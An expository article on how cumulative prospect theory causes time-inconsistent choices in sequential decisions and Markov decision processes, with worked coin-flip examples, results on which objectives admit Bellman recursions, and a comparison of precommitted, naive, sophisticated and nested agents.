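# Time inconsistency of cumulative prospect theory in sequential decisions

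## Cumulative prospect theory and sequential decision problems

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) presented cumulative prospect theory (CPT) in *Advances in Prospect Theory* as a description of how people choose between gambles, not as a standard of rational choice. It is an alternative to expected utility theory, an older theory in which a person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the results.

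Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) deals with one gamble at a time, but many real decisions come in sequences. An investor can sell today or hold for another month, and a gambler can leave the table or play another round. If an agent picks the plan whose final result has the highest CPT score, that plan is often no longer the best one partway through, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Economists call this time inconsistency.

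### How CPT scores a gamble

The score begins with a reference point, the outcome level that separates gains from losses. If the reference point is the money a person has now, a $20 prize is a gain of 20, and the size of the person's bank balance plays no part. (Expected utility theory usually attaches utility to total wealth.) A value function v then gives the worth of each gain or loss x:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains (x ≥ 0)

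v(x) = −2.25 · (−x)^0.88 for losses (x < 0)

The exponent 0.88 makes the function concave for gains and convex for losses, so a second $100 won adds slightly less value than the first, and a second $100 lost hurts slightly less. The factor 2.25, usually written λ (lambda), measures loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

Probabilities also pass through a nonlinear transformation, the weighting function:

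w(p) = p^d / (p^d + (1 − p)^d)^(1/d)

When d = 1, w(p) = p. Smaller values of d raise small probabilities and lower moderate and large ones. At d = 0.65, w(1/2) = 0.439, w(1/4) = 0.293 and w(1/32) = 0.093, so the 1/32 chance of winning five fair bets in a row gets about three times its actual weight. Barberis (2009), in *A Model of Casino Gambling*, notes that d has to exceed 0.28, because below that w does not increase with p over the whole range.

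CPT does not apply w to the probability of each outcome separately. Kahneman and Tversky's original prospect theory of 1979 did, and the method breaks down when a gamble has many outcomes. Suppose a lottery has twenty prizes, all slightly different and all just under $100, each with probability 1/20. Since w(1/20) is about 0.12, the twenty weights add up to about 2.4, and the lottery scores far above a certain $100, although every one of its prizes is worse. The cure, which the economist John Quiggin proposed in 1982, is to transform cumulative probabilities. For a gain x, one takes the probability of doing at least as well as x and the probability of doing strictly better, applies w to both, and subtracts. For a loss one counts from the other end:

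decision weight of a gain x = w(P(X ≥ x)) − w(P(X > x))

decision weight of a loss x = w(P(X ≤ x)) − w(P(X < x))

The CPT score of the gamble X is the sum of each outcome's value times its decision weight. If all the outcomes are gains, the differences cancel in a chain and the weights add up to w(1) = 1, so the twenty-prize lottery can no longer score higher than $100. If a gamble has both gains and losses, its weights may add up to more or less than 1.

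Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the formula with the roll of a die. The player wins the number rolled, in dollars, if it is even and loses that amount if it is odd. The expected gain is 50 cents. They do not specify the functions, so the following calculation uses those given above, with d = 0.65.

| Outcome | Decision weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| +6 | w(1/6) = 0.236 | 4.84 | 1.14 |
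| +4 | w(1/3) − w(1/6) = 0.108 | 3.39 | 0.37 |
| +2 | w(1/2) − w(1/3) = 0.095 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| −1 | w(1/2) − w(1/3) = 0.095 | −2.25 | −0.21 |
| −3 | w(1/3) − w(1/6) = 0.108 | −5.92 | −0.64 |
| −5 | w(1/6) = 0.236 | −9.27 | −2.19 |

The total is −1.36 and declining scores 0, so a CPT agent turns down the bet despite its favourable odds. Loss aversion accounts for the refusal, since the total would be +0.33 with λ = 1. Probability weighting makes little difference here (setting d = 1 gives −1.23) because it increases the weight of both the best and the worst outcome.

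Probability weighting matters much more when one tail is long. Barberis gives the example of a 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000, which people typically prefer to a certain $5, the gamble's expected value. The weight w(0.001) is about 0.011, eleven times the true probability, so the gamble scores 19.9 and the sure $5 scores 4.1. With the signs reversed, the 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000 scores −44.7 and a sure loss of $5 scores −9.3, so the same agent would pay $5 to avoid the risk. An agent with one set of parameters therefore buys both lottery tickets and insurance. The lottery ticket is a right-skewed gamble, meaning one with a small chance of a large gain.

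As Barberis stresses, the agent in the lottery example knows that the probability of winning is exactly 0.001. The decision weight expresses how much that chance matters to the agent, not a mistaken belief about the odds. A better forecast would therefore not change the agent's choice or prevent a later change of plan that comes from the weights.

Returns in sequential problems can take a great many values, or a continuum of them, and for these an integral is more convenient than a sum. Lepel and Barakat (2024), in *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning*, write it in this form:

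CPT(X) = ∫ w₊(P(u⁺(X) > z)) dz − ∫ w₋(P(u⁻(X) > z)) dz, with both integrals running from 0 to infinity

Here u⁺(X) is the value of the gain, or zero if there is none, and u⁻(X) is the size of the (negative) value of the loss, or zero if there is none. The subscripts allow gains and losses to have different weighting functions. For the die, the first integral is the area under a staircase whose height is w(1/2) until z reaches v(2), then w(1/3) until v(4), then w(1/6) until v(6). This area is 1.68, the sum of the table's first three rows. If the weighting functions leave probabilities unchanged and the value function is x, the formula reduces to the expected value.

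### Where the numbers come from

The parameters are medians from an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman tested 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford in three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble beside a list of sure amounts, the student chose between the gamble and each amount, and the switching point gave the gamble's cash equivalent. The exponent was 0.88 for both gains and losses, λ was 2.25, and the weighting parameter was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Barberis uses the average weighting parameter, 0.65, for both, which simplifies the arithmetic and makes little difference because the two weighting curves are close together.

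The qualitative pattern is better supported than the exact numerical estimates. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four risk attitudes that the theory implies, seeking risk for unlikely gains and likely losses and avoiding it for likely gains and unlikely losses. The students received a flat fee whatever they chose, so one could object that people would choose more carefully with real stakes. Tversky and Kahneman respond by citing an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata in which students in Beijing could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. These students still valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value.

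The formula for w is less reliable at extreme probabilities. Its inventors claim a good fit only between 0.05 and 0.95, and they warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them altogether. Both 1/32 and 0.001 are below 0.05, so w(1/32) and w(0.001) are extrapolations from the data.

Quiggin's own theory, rank-dependent utility, weights cumulative probabilities but has no reference point. It is simpler and also produces time inconsistency, but one of Tversky and Kahneman's tests shows why they added a reference point. Students faced an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50. If the possible loss grew by $30, to $50, the median student wanted the possible gain to grow by $62. The experimenters then added $70 to every amount, so that nobody could lose anything. The median student now wanted only $29 more on the larger prize to make up for a $30 cut in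 the smaller one. A theory with no special point at zero cannot account for so sharp a change.

### Decisions in sequence

The standard model of a sequential problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter in Sutton and Barto's introductory textbook on reinforcement learning, describes it as a loop. At each time step, an agent observes a state and chooses an action. The environment then delivers a numerical reward and moves to the next state. The probabilities of the reward and next state depend only on the current state and action, so the state must contain everything about the past that affects what comes next.

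The return is the total reward over the trajectory, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T, where the horizon T is the number of steps. Many applications discount later rewards, but the examples here do not. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability of each action, to every situation. Once the policy is fixed, the return is a random variable with a definite distribution, just like the payoff of a gamble. Reinforcement learning usually ranks policies by expected return, but an agent can instead rank them by the CPT score of their returns.

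The two-flip problem is a small example of how the usual method works. The player flips a fair coin and wins $10 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the game ends and the player gets nothing. After heads, the player can stop and keep the $10 or flip a second fair coin, winning another $12 on heads and losing the $10 on tails. The possible returns are $0, $10 and $22, and the player has a choice only in the state "ten dollars up".

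The Bellman recursion, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, solves such problems from the end backwards. Let V_t(s) be the state value, the largest expected reward still to come from state s at time t. At the horizon nothing is left to collect, so V_T(s) = 0. Before that,

V_t(s) = max over actions a of E[ R + V_{t+1}(s′) ]

where R is the next reward, s′ is the next state, and the expectation is over both. In the state "ten dollars up", stopping brings a further 0 and flipping brings ½ · 12 − ½ · 10 = 1. Flipping is better, and the state value is 1. At the start, the value is ½ · (10 + 1) + ½ · 0 = 5.5. Scoring the two complete plans confirms it: stopping after heads has an expected return of ½ · 10 = 5, and flipping again has ¼ · 22 = 5.5.

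Any two plans are easy to compare directly, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 10 states, 2 actions in each and 20 steps, there are 2^200 ways to assign an action to every state at every step, while the recursion needs only 200 comparisons. Two properties of expected return make this possible. First, the $10 already won appears in both options at the second coin, so it cancels and the player can consider only what is still to come. Second, the expected return of the whole game is an average of the expected returns after heads and after tails, so improving either branch improves the whole. Lepel and Barakat replace the expectation with the CPT score and point out that this score satisfies no Bellman equation.

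### Time consistency

Besides being fast, the recursion produces a plan that the player has no reason to abandon, because the comparison that settles the plan for "ten dollars up" is the same one the player will make on getting there. This is an example of time consistency, which Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) define in *Decoupling Time and Risk* as the requirement that the policy that is best at the outset still be best at every later decision the agent reaches.

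Shapiro and Li (2026), in *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization*, point out that this wording does not specify which criterion the agent uses at the later points. They show that for a broad class of risk measures, and for a policy that no other policy uniformly beats, one can construct later criteria under which that policy counts as time consistent. Calling a policy inconsistent therefore means little unless the agent's later criterion is specified. For CPT, the natural choice is for the agent to keep the same reference point, value function and weighting function, and apply them to the distribution of the total return given what has happened so far.

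Let π be a policy with the highest score at the start. It is time consistent if, at every time t and after every history h that can occur under π, no other way of continuing from h gives the total return a higher score, conditional on h, than continuing with π. A problem is time inconsistent for an agent when the policies that are best at the start fail this test. A policy fails only if, after some history, the agent prefers a different continuation from the one it had planned for that history. Learning how the first coin fell is not itself a failure, because a policy already specifies what to do after heads and after tails.

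The most familiar source of such reversals is impatience. Moghimi and colleagues repeat an example in which an agent can have $1 on one day or $1.10 on the next. Under hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward t days away by 1 + t, the agent prefers $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow, but prefers $1.10 in 366 days to $1 in 365. When day 365 arrives, it prefers the $1. Under CPT, reversals can arise without impatience, even in a game that lasts a minute, because the probabilities of the final outcomes change as the game goes on and their decision weights do not change in proportion to them.

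Predicting what an agent with such preferences will do at the second coin requires knowing its best plan, whether it foresees its change of mind, and whether it can commit to a plan in advance.

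## Why the value of a whole return cannot be computed step by step

The Bellman recursion finds the best plan for expected return but not for a CPT score, because expectations have two properties that CPT scores lack.

### What a recursion needs

One of them is the tower property, by which the overall average equals the average of the conditional averages:

E[X] = E[ E[X | first flip] ]

Because of this property, the recursion can replace everything that may follow a state with a single number, the state's value, and carry only that number back to earlier states.

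The recursion also requires a ranking of actions that does not depend on the rest of the plan. An agent working backwards chooses the action in a late state before any earlier action, so it does not yet know how likely it is to reach that state. Defourny, Ernst and Wehenkel, in *Risk-Aware Decision Making and Dynamic Programming*, give a two-step example in which the agent maximizes expected return but must keep at least a 50% chance of ending with a gain. In one intermediate state, it chooses between a 20% chance of winning 10 and a 60% chance of winning 1, and loses 1 if the bet fails. If the agent reaches this state with probability 0.2, it can take the riskier bet, because cautious choices elsewhere bring the overall chance of a gain to 52%. If it reaches the state with probability 0.6, the same bet leaves an overall chance of at most 36%, below the required 50%.

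A dynamic risk measure assigns a monetary value to a random loss at each date. Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) prove in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that such a measure satisfies a recursion exactly when any position that is no riskier than another in every state tomorrow is also no riskier today. CPT fails the corresponding test in a game with two coins.

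### The reversal in the two-flip problem

In this version of the two-flip problem, the first coin pays $50 on heads and nothing on tails. After heads, the player can keep the $50 or flip again for $100 or nothing. The player values outcomes linearly, v(x) = x, with a reference point of zero and d = 0.65. Both plans have an expected return of $25, so any preference between them comes from the probability weights.

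| Action after heads | Score before the first flip | Score after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the $50 | 50 · w(1/2) = 21.9 | 50 |
| Flip again | 100 · w(1/4) = 29.3 | 100 · w(1/2) = 43.9 |

Before the game, the best plan is to flip again after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, keeping the $50 is better. (What the player then does depends on whether it foresaw the reversal and whether it can bind itself.)

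When the first coin lands heads, the probability of each prize doubles, from 1/2 to 1 for the $50 and from 1/4 to 1/2 for the $100. But the decision weight of the $50 rises by a factor of 2.28, from 0.439 to 1, while that of the $100 rises by a factor of only 1.50, from 0.293 to 0.439. In *When to Quit Gambling, if You Must!*, Hu, Obłój and Zhou (2021) attribute a CPT gambler's changes of plan in a casino to the same cause, the changing strength of the weighting on the same event.

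They also note that weighted probabilities have no tower property. In the two-flip problem, replacing the second flip with its own score, 43.9, and then scoring an even chance of 43.9 gives 19.3. Scoring the two flips together gives 29.3. The results differ because w(1/2) · w(1/2) = 0.193, while w(1/4) = 0.293.

The ranking of the two actions also depends on what happens after tails. If tails pays $100 instead of nothing, with everything else unchanged, the plan to flip again yields $100 with probability 3/4 and scores 100 · w(3/4) = 59.9. The plan to keep the $50 yields $50 or $100 and scores 50 + 50 · w(1/2) = 71.9, so keeping is now the best plan. This change happens once the tails payment exceeds about $29. The player can no longer receive that payment after heads, but it changes the ranks and cumulative probabilities of the other prizes, and therefore their decision weights. A player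 who looks only at what is still possible after heads must choose the same action in both versions, and so will depart from the best initial plan in one of them.

The better plan also depends on the probability of reaching the second coin. If a biased first coin lands heads with probability p, planning to flip the second coin is worth 100 · w(p/2) and planning to keep the $50 is worth 50 · w(p). Keeping the $50 is the better plan only when p exceeds about 0.97.

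A different weighting function can fix one of these faults but not the other. Under w(p) = √p, the product rule w(pq) = w(p) · w(q) holds, and the original reversal disappears. But the outcomes in the other branch still affect the weights, so if the sure prize is $65 and tails pays $100, the player plans to keep the $65 (89.7 against 86.6) but after heads prefers to flip (70.7 against 65).

### The common-ratio effect

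The reversal is a version of the common-ratio effect, a pattern seen in single choices. A person prefers a sure $50 to a 1/2 chance of $100, yet prefers a 1/4 chance of $100 to a 1/2 chance of $50. The second choice halves every probability in the first. Under expected utility, with the utility of nothing set to zero, this halves the expected utility of both options, so the preference cannot change. In the two-flip problem, the first coin does the halving. Before the first flip, the person therefore plans to gamble for the $100, but if that flip succeeds, they take the sure $50 instead.

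The independence axiom of expected utility rules out this pattern. It requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leave their ranking unchanged. Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, cite Mark Machina for the point that preferences violating this axiom lead to dynamic inconsistency, at least if the agent does not update them adequately. This qualification matters because a player who kept using the weights from the start of the game, 0.439 and 0.293, would still want to flip after heads.

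Defourny and colleagues find such behaviour questionable because the agent would be taking account of states that it knows have not occurred. This objection applies more strongly to using the old weights to choose at the second coin than to using them to choose a plan beforehand, when every outcome is still possible.

### A curved value function is easier to repair

CPT differs from expected return in its value function as well as its weights, and the value function alone is enough to make the simple recursion fail. Suppose an agent does not reweight probabilities and values outcomes linearly except for loss aversion with λ = 2.25. It can accept or refuse a coin flip that wins $12 or loses $10. If it has won nothing so far, the flip scores ½ · 12 − ½ · 22.5 = −5.25 against 0 for refusing, so the agent refuses. If it has already won $10, the flip leads to a total of $22 or $0 and scores 11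 against 10 for refusing, so the agent accepts. The money already won would cancel out of this comparison under expected return, but here it affects the choice because it determines how far the agent is from the reference point.

The remedy is to add the accumulated reward, z, to the state and to apply the value function only at the end:

V_T(s, z) = v(z)

V_t(s, z) = max over actions a of E[ V_{t+1}(s′, z + R) ]

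This is an ordinary Bellman recursion on a larger state space. The objective E[v(return)] is still an expectation, so the tower property holds, and z is the only information about the past that the recursion needs. Bäuerle and Rieder, in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, prove that the method finds an optimal policy for any continuous, strictly increasing utility function. They assume that rewards at each step are positive and bounded, the set of available actions is compact, and rewards and transition probabilities satisfy continuity conditions. Requiring positive rewards is a mild restriction when the number of steps is fixed, since one can add a constant to every reward and raise the reference point to match. If rewards are discounted, the state needs one more variable to track the accumulated discount factor.

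The repair works for a fixed reference point (a moving one is a separate source of inconsistency), but it does not address probability weighting. In the two-flip problem, only one history leads to the second coin, and a player there has accumulated exactly $50. Adding z to the state therefore gives the player no new information, and the scores are still 50 and 43.9.

### What accumulated reward does for CPT

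Accumulated reward is still useful under CPT because a policy that tracks it does not need the full history of states, actions and rewards. Lepel and Barakat prove this for any objective that depends only on the distribution of the return. For every policy in an MDP with a finite horizon and a reward fixed by the state and action, there is another policy that depends only on the state, the time and the accumulated reward and has exactly the same distribution of returns.

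The proof builds the second policy by averaging the original policy over histories. At each combination of state, time and accumulated reward, the second policy takes each action with the probability that the original policy takes it, given that combination. For example, suppose that only two histories lead to the same state at the same time with the same $10 accumulated. The original policy continues after one, which has probability 0.3, and stops after the other, which has probability 0.1. The second policy does not distinguish the two histories, so it continues with probability 0.3/0.4 = 3/4.

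The two policies start from the same state with nothing accumulated. If they have the same joint distribution of state and accumulated reward at time t, then the construction gives them the same joint distribution of state, accumulated reward and action. The distribution of the next state and total depends only on these three, so the two policies also agree at time t + 1 and, by induction, at the horizon. At the horizon the accumulated reward is the return, so the policies have equal CPT scores. The new policy may randomize where the old one did not, and randomization can be necessary for the best CPT score.

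This result guarantees that some policy of the simpler form is as good as any other, so the search can be limited to policies of that form. But the proof derives the action probabilities from a complete policy that is already known. The result does not show that an agent can find the right action at (s, z, t) by comparing scores there, and in the two-flip problem that comparison gives the wrong answer.

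In Barberis's casino model, a gambler may place up to T fair $1 bets and chooses when to leave. Finding the best strategy takes a lot of computation even though the state already includes the accumulated winnings as well as the round. The gambler can stop or continue at T(T + 1)/2 points, so a search without randomization has to compare 2^15 = 32,768 strategies for five bets and 2^28, about 268 million, for seven. On a desktop computer, Hu and colleagues needed 39 seconds for five bets and 27 hours for seven, and they estimated 300 days for eight.

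### Which objectives allow a recursion

One could hope that some cleverer valuation at the later dates would make CPT recursive. Kupper and Schachermayer's first theorem rules this out. It concerns certainty equivalents, where the certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good. They consider bounded payoffs in a model with infinitely many periods and fresh, continuously distributed randomness in each, and they require that the certainty equivalent

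- equal x for a sure payoff of x, rise strictly when the payoff improves, and vary continuously with the payoff;
- depend only on the payoff's distribution (law invariance);
- be time consistent, meaning that each later date has a valuation of its own that ignores branches no longer possible, and that replacing the payoff with this valuation leaves the initial certainty equivalent unchanged;
- fall below x for a gamble between x + ε and x − ε once the chance of the better outcome is small enough.

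A certainty equivalent has all these properties if and only if it has the form

c(X) = u⁻¹( E[u(X)] )

for a continuous, strictly increasing function u. This is expected utility, expressed as a sum of money.

The theorem does not assume a particular form for the later valuations, so it covers more than the natural choice of reapplying the same CPT functions. It is consistent with Shapiro and Li's construction of later criteria that justify a given policy, because the theorem concerns a single family of valuations that must work for every payoff and ignore branches that can no longer occur. The two versions of the two-flip problem show why CPT cannot satisfy these conditions. Any such valuation must assign the second flip the same worth after heads, whether tails would have paid nothing or $100. But CPT ranks the plan to flip higher in the first version, which requires a worth above $50, and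 the plan to keep higher in the second, which requires a worth of $50 or less.

Kupper and Schachermayer's second theorem adds cash invariance, the requirement that a sure extra $10 raise the value of every gamble by exactly $10. For objectives that also respond to every possible loss, however unlikely, this leaves only the entropic family:

value of X = −(1/γ) · ln E[exp(−γX)]

The expected value is the limiting case γ = 0, and the worst possible outcome is the limit as γ goes to infinity. Beiglböck and colleagues prove the same result for as few as two periods, so it does not depend on an infinite horizon.

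The entropic family comes from exponential utility, which also removes the need to track accumulated reward. Since exp(γ(z + R)) = exp(γz) · exp(γR), the money already won, z, multiplies the value of every action by the same positive factor and cannot change the ranking. Bäuerle and Rieder use this fact to derive a recursion without z, which they illustrate with a repeated even-money bet. A risk-averse gambler with utility −exp(−γx), who wins with probability p > 1/2 and can borrow freely, should always stake ln(p/(1 − p))/(2γ). For γ = 0.01 and p = 0.6, that is about $20, whether the gambler owns $50 or $5,000.

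Lepel and Barakat also report the converse, that among continuous, increasing utility functions only affine and exponential ones guarantee an optimal policy that ignores accumulated reward. They credit it to Bäuerle and Rieder, whose paper proves only that exponential utility is sufficient. The converse holds because, if money already won is never to matter, u(x + m) and u(x) must rank all gambles alike for every amount m. Under expected utility they do so only if u(x + m) = a(m) · u(x) + b(m) with a(m) > 0, and the continuous, increasing solutions of this equation are affine or exponential.

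Reinforcement learning researchers have asked whether an algorithm could avoid these limits by carrying the whole distribution of future returns backwards instead of one number. Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023), in *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, prove that even then, dynamic programming can exactly optimize only generalized means when the horizon is finite and there is no discounting. Which objectives can be optimized depends on the setting. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) gives finite-horizon examples of objectives outside expected utility that its version of the method can optimize, and leaves open whether any exist for an infinite horizon with discounting.

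Under probability weighting, affine and exponential utility no longer guarantee that the value of a whole return can be computed step by step. The two-flip problem uses linear values, which are a case of affine utility, and the reversal still occurs. For exponential utility, Lepel and Barakat construct a counterexample with u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/2) and a weighting function that gives the best 10% of outcomes half of the total weight. The agent first receives 0 or 1 with equal probability, then chooses between a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 2.

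Without weighting, the agent takes the sure 1 whether the first reward was 0 or 1, since u(1) = 0.393 exceeds ½ · u(2) = 0.316. With weighting, the best policy that ignores the first reward gambles with probability 0.4 and scores 0.616. A policy that gambles with probability 0.4 after receiving 1, and never after receiving 0, scores 0.625. Both policies give the agent a 10% chance of the highest return, 3, but the first also gambles after a reward of 0, which risks ending with nothing and cannot produce a 3. The margin is small and the weighting function is artificial, but one counterexample is enough to show that exponential utility no longer makes accumulated reward irrelevant under weighting.

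Beiglböck and colleagues single out law invariance, one of the conditions in Kupper and Schachermayer's theorems, as unusually strong for problems that unfold over time. It requires an agent to value two bets equally if they have the same distribution, even when the agent learns the result of one tomorrow and of the other only at the end. If the valuation may depend on when uncertainty resolves, many more recursive risk measures are possible, each built by applying a one-period measure to the next period's value. Under CPT, this step-by-step method gives the figure of 19.3 in the two-flip problem, which measures the value of a different objective from the 29.3 that the player assigns to the return as a whole.

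## Four kinds of agent: precommitted, naive, sophisticated and nested

The usual classification of agents with time-inconsistent preferences comes from a paper about saving. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) considered a model without risk in which a person spreads a fixed stock of consumption over time, gives later dates less weight, and may revise the plan at any moment. The person keeps to the original plan only if the weight falls at a constant rate. Otherwise, the person's later preferences conflict with the plan. Someone who overlooks this conflict, whom Strotz calls a spendthrift, keeps changing plans. Someone who notices it can precommit by closing off later options or attaching a penalty to them. If that is impossible, the person can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

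Economists now distinguish naive, precommitted and sophisticated agents. *General Stopping Behaviors of Naïve and Non-Committed Sophisticated Agents* (Huang, Nguyen-Huu and Zhou, 2019) applies these types to stopping problems with probability weighting. All three agents have the same valuation and differ only in how they act on it, while the nested agent has a different valuation.

### Definitions for a Markov decision process

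Let J(π | h) be the CPT score of the total return, given the history h, if policy π governs every choice from then on. The agent scores the return the same way at every history.

A precommitted agent finds a policy that maximizes J(π | h₀), where h₀ is the start, and follows it after every history. The definition does not specify what makes the agent keep to the plan. A gambler in Barberis's casino, for example, might keep to it by bringing only a little cash and leaving the ATM card at home.

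After every history h, a naive agent finds a policy π_h that maximizes J(π | h) and takes its first action. It expects to carry out the rest of the policy, but solves the problem again at the next history. Its behaviour therefore consists of the first actions of many plans, and can be poor by the agent's own standards at every date. *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?* (Zhang, 2023) gives a continuous-time example without risk in which a single fixed plan has a cost one sixth lower than naive behaviour, whatever the date of assessment.

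A sophisticated agent follows an equilibrium policy π*, which satisfies

J(π* | h) ≥ J(a, then π* | h)

for every history h and every action a available there. The right-hand side is the score of taking a once and then returning to π*. When the horizon is finite, the agent can work backwards, choosing each action as the best response to the choices it will make later. Unlike the Bellman recursion, this procedure carries the later choices back, not their scores, and the agent scores the whole return afresh at each history.

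For a nested agent, let z be the accumulated reward, measured from the reference point, and let C(X) = v⁻¹(CPT(X)) be the certainty equivalent of the gamble X. The agent takes the maximizing action in this recursion:

V_T(s, z) = z

V_t(s, z) = max over actions a of C( V_{t+1}(s′, z + R) )

At each step, a nested agent faces a gamble whose prizes are the values of the possible next states. Dillenberger and Segal (2015) describe a model of the same form, in which a person who is unsure of the odds replaces each possible set of odds with its certainty equivalent, then evaluates the lottery over these amounts with the same formula. A nested agent has no reason to abandon its plan because its values satisfy a recursion, but the plan may not maximize J at the start.

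### The agents in the two-flip problem

Suppose the player can take a sure $25 instead of playing the two-flip game with prizes of $50 and $100. Since values are linear, the $25 has a value of 25, compared with 29.3 for the plan to flip again after heads and 21.9 for the plan to keep the $50.

The precommitted agent enters and, after heads, flips again. The naive agent enters with the same plan, but after heads it compares 50 with 43.9 and keeps the $50. It has therefore refused $25 in favour of an even chance of $50, which it scored at only 21.9. (It loses nothing on average, since all three options have an expected payoff of $25.)

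The sophisticated agent foresees that it would keep the $50, so it cannot follow the plan worth 29.3. It compares 21.9 with 25 and declines to play. The nested agent also declines, because it values the position after heads at 50 and an even chance of 50 at 21.9, which is less than 25.

The sophisticated and nested agents choose differently if the sure prize after heads is reduced to $40. Flipping again is then better than keeping the $40, whether judged before the first flip (29.3 against 17.6) or after heads (43.9 against 40). Because the two judgments agree, the precommitted, naive and sophisticated agents all enter and flip again after heads. The nested agent replaces the second flip with its value of 43.9, values an even chance of that amount at 19.3, and takes the $25 instead of entering.

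| Agent | Sure $50 after heads | Sure $40 after heads |
|---|---|---|
| Precommitted | Enters, flips again (29.3) | Enters, flips again (29.3) |
| Naive | Enters, then keeps the $50 (21.9) | Enters, flips again (29.3) |
| Sophisticated | Takes the $25 (25) | Enters, flips again (29.3) |
| Nested | Takes the $25 (25) | Takes the $25 (25) |

The figures in brackets are the CPT scores of what each agent actually does, evaluated before the first flip. No agent can score higher than the precommitted agent, because the precommitted agent maximizes this score.

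A sophisticated agent sometimes enters even when its plans conflict. The conflict arises for any sure prize between about $44 and $67, but above about $57 the agent values an even chance of the prize more than the $25, so it enters. With a prize of $60, the naive, sophisticated and nested agents all enter and keep the $60. An observer could not tell them apart by their actions, although only the naive agent expected to do something else.

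### Is time inconsistency a defect?

Huang and colleagues regard time-inconsistent models as mainly descriptive, a way to say how different agents behave and not to advise them. That is enough for CPT as Tversky and Kahneman presented it. But some decision theorists have used the naive agent's reversal to argue that no rational person would have such preferences. The argument has three premises, which Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, sets out in detail:

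- Reduction: only the final outcomes and their overall probabilities matter. Planning to flip again is the same as holding a 1/4 chance of $100.
- Consequentialism: the agent ignores risks that are already resolved and chooses as if the problem began at the present moment. After heads, it faces a plain choice between $50 and a 1/2 chance of $100.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent does what it planned to do.

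Suppose that with probability p an agent will get to choose between gambles A and B, and that otherwise it will receive a prize Q. If it prefers A to B outright, consequentialism implies that it will choose A when given the choice. Dynamic consistency then implies that it planned to choose A, and reduction implies that it prefers a chance p of A to the same chance of B, with Q otherwise in both cases. The independence axiom requires this same link between the two preferences. CPT violates independence, so a CPT agent must violate at least one of consequentialism, dynamic consistency and reduction in some problems.

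Lotito traces the argument to Howard Raiffa, who in 1968 used an urn with 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball brings the prize Q, and a white one brings a choice between $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. It seems natural that the choice after a white ball should not depend on what Q would have been, and that a choice announced five minutes before the draw should be the same as one made five minutes after it. Accepting both commits a person to independence. Yet in the equivalent single choices, known as the Allais paradox, people typically prefer the sure million when Q is $1 million and the gamble when Q is nothing.

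The naive agent gives up dynamic consistency. The sophisticated agent gives up reduction, but only for plans it has to carry out in stages. If a machine played both flips automatically, the sophisticated agent would choose the machine over the $25, because it values a 1/4 chance of $100 at 29.3. It declines only when it must make the second choice itself. The nested agent rejects reduction more thoroughly, since it values a 1/4 chance of $100 at 29.3 when one draw decides the outcome and at 19.3 when two coin flips do. The argument does not apply to a precommitted agent with an external device, because the device removes the second choice.

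#### Hammond's defence of consequentialism

The economist Peter Hammond gives the most formal version of the case for expected utility in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (1992). He considers behaviour in every finite decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events. His "consequentialism" is a broader condition than the premise above. It requires the agent to end up with the same gamble in any two trees that offer the same gambles over final outcomes, whatever the order of choices and chance events. A separate consistency condition requires the agent to behave in the remaining part of a tree as it would if that part were the whole problem. Together these conditions imply independence, and adding continuity in the probabilities yields expected utility.

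In the two-flip problem, an agent can choose its second move before or after the first coin lands. Both versions offer the same two gambles, so Hammond's conditions require the same choice in each. He objects that other theories can lead people to change their plans when nothing unforeseen has happened. This objection is strong against naive behaviour but weaker against a sophisticated agent, which expects its later choices. The sophisticated agent still violates his conditions, because its behaviour depends on the structure of the tree.

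#### Machina's reply and resolute choice

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the premise that past risks no longer matter. In a passage that Lotito quotes, he describes a risk the agent has borne as "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but still relevant. At a later choice, the agent should put the resolved branches back into the gamble with their original probabilities and apply its original preferences. After heads, the two-flip player therefore still compares 29.3 with 21.9 and flips again.

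Machina's rule restores dynamic consistency, but it makes choices depend on where the agent starts counting past risks. A person offered only a choice between $50 and a coin flip for $100 takes the $50, whereas Machina's agent takes the gamble if a winning flip came first. Everyone has many resolved risks in their past, so the rule must specify which ones count.

The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a similar solution, resolute choice. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best at the start and carries it out without any external device, even if it would choose differently in a fresh problem. Lotito treats this as substantially equivalent to Machina's approach, since both agents enter the two-flip game and flip again. However, Machina's agent flips again because it prefers to once it counts the risk it has borne, while the resolute agent would take the $50 in a fresh choice but acts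 on its earlier decision.

Resolve is attractive because it scores 29.3, compared with 25 for the sophisticated agent. Strotz had already rejected this reasoning, holding that it is not rational to follow an old plan merely because it was once the best. Zhang is more sympathetic to cooperation between an agent's present and future selves. He gives a problem where the only equilibrium is worse than another plan at every moment before the end, and asks why an agent would treat its own future selves as opponents. But every earlier self gains from cooperating in that example, whereas in the two-flip problem the self that has just won $50 would have to exchange it for a gamble it scores at 43.9.

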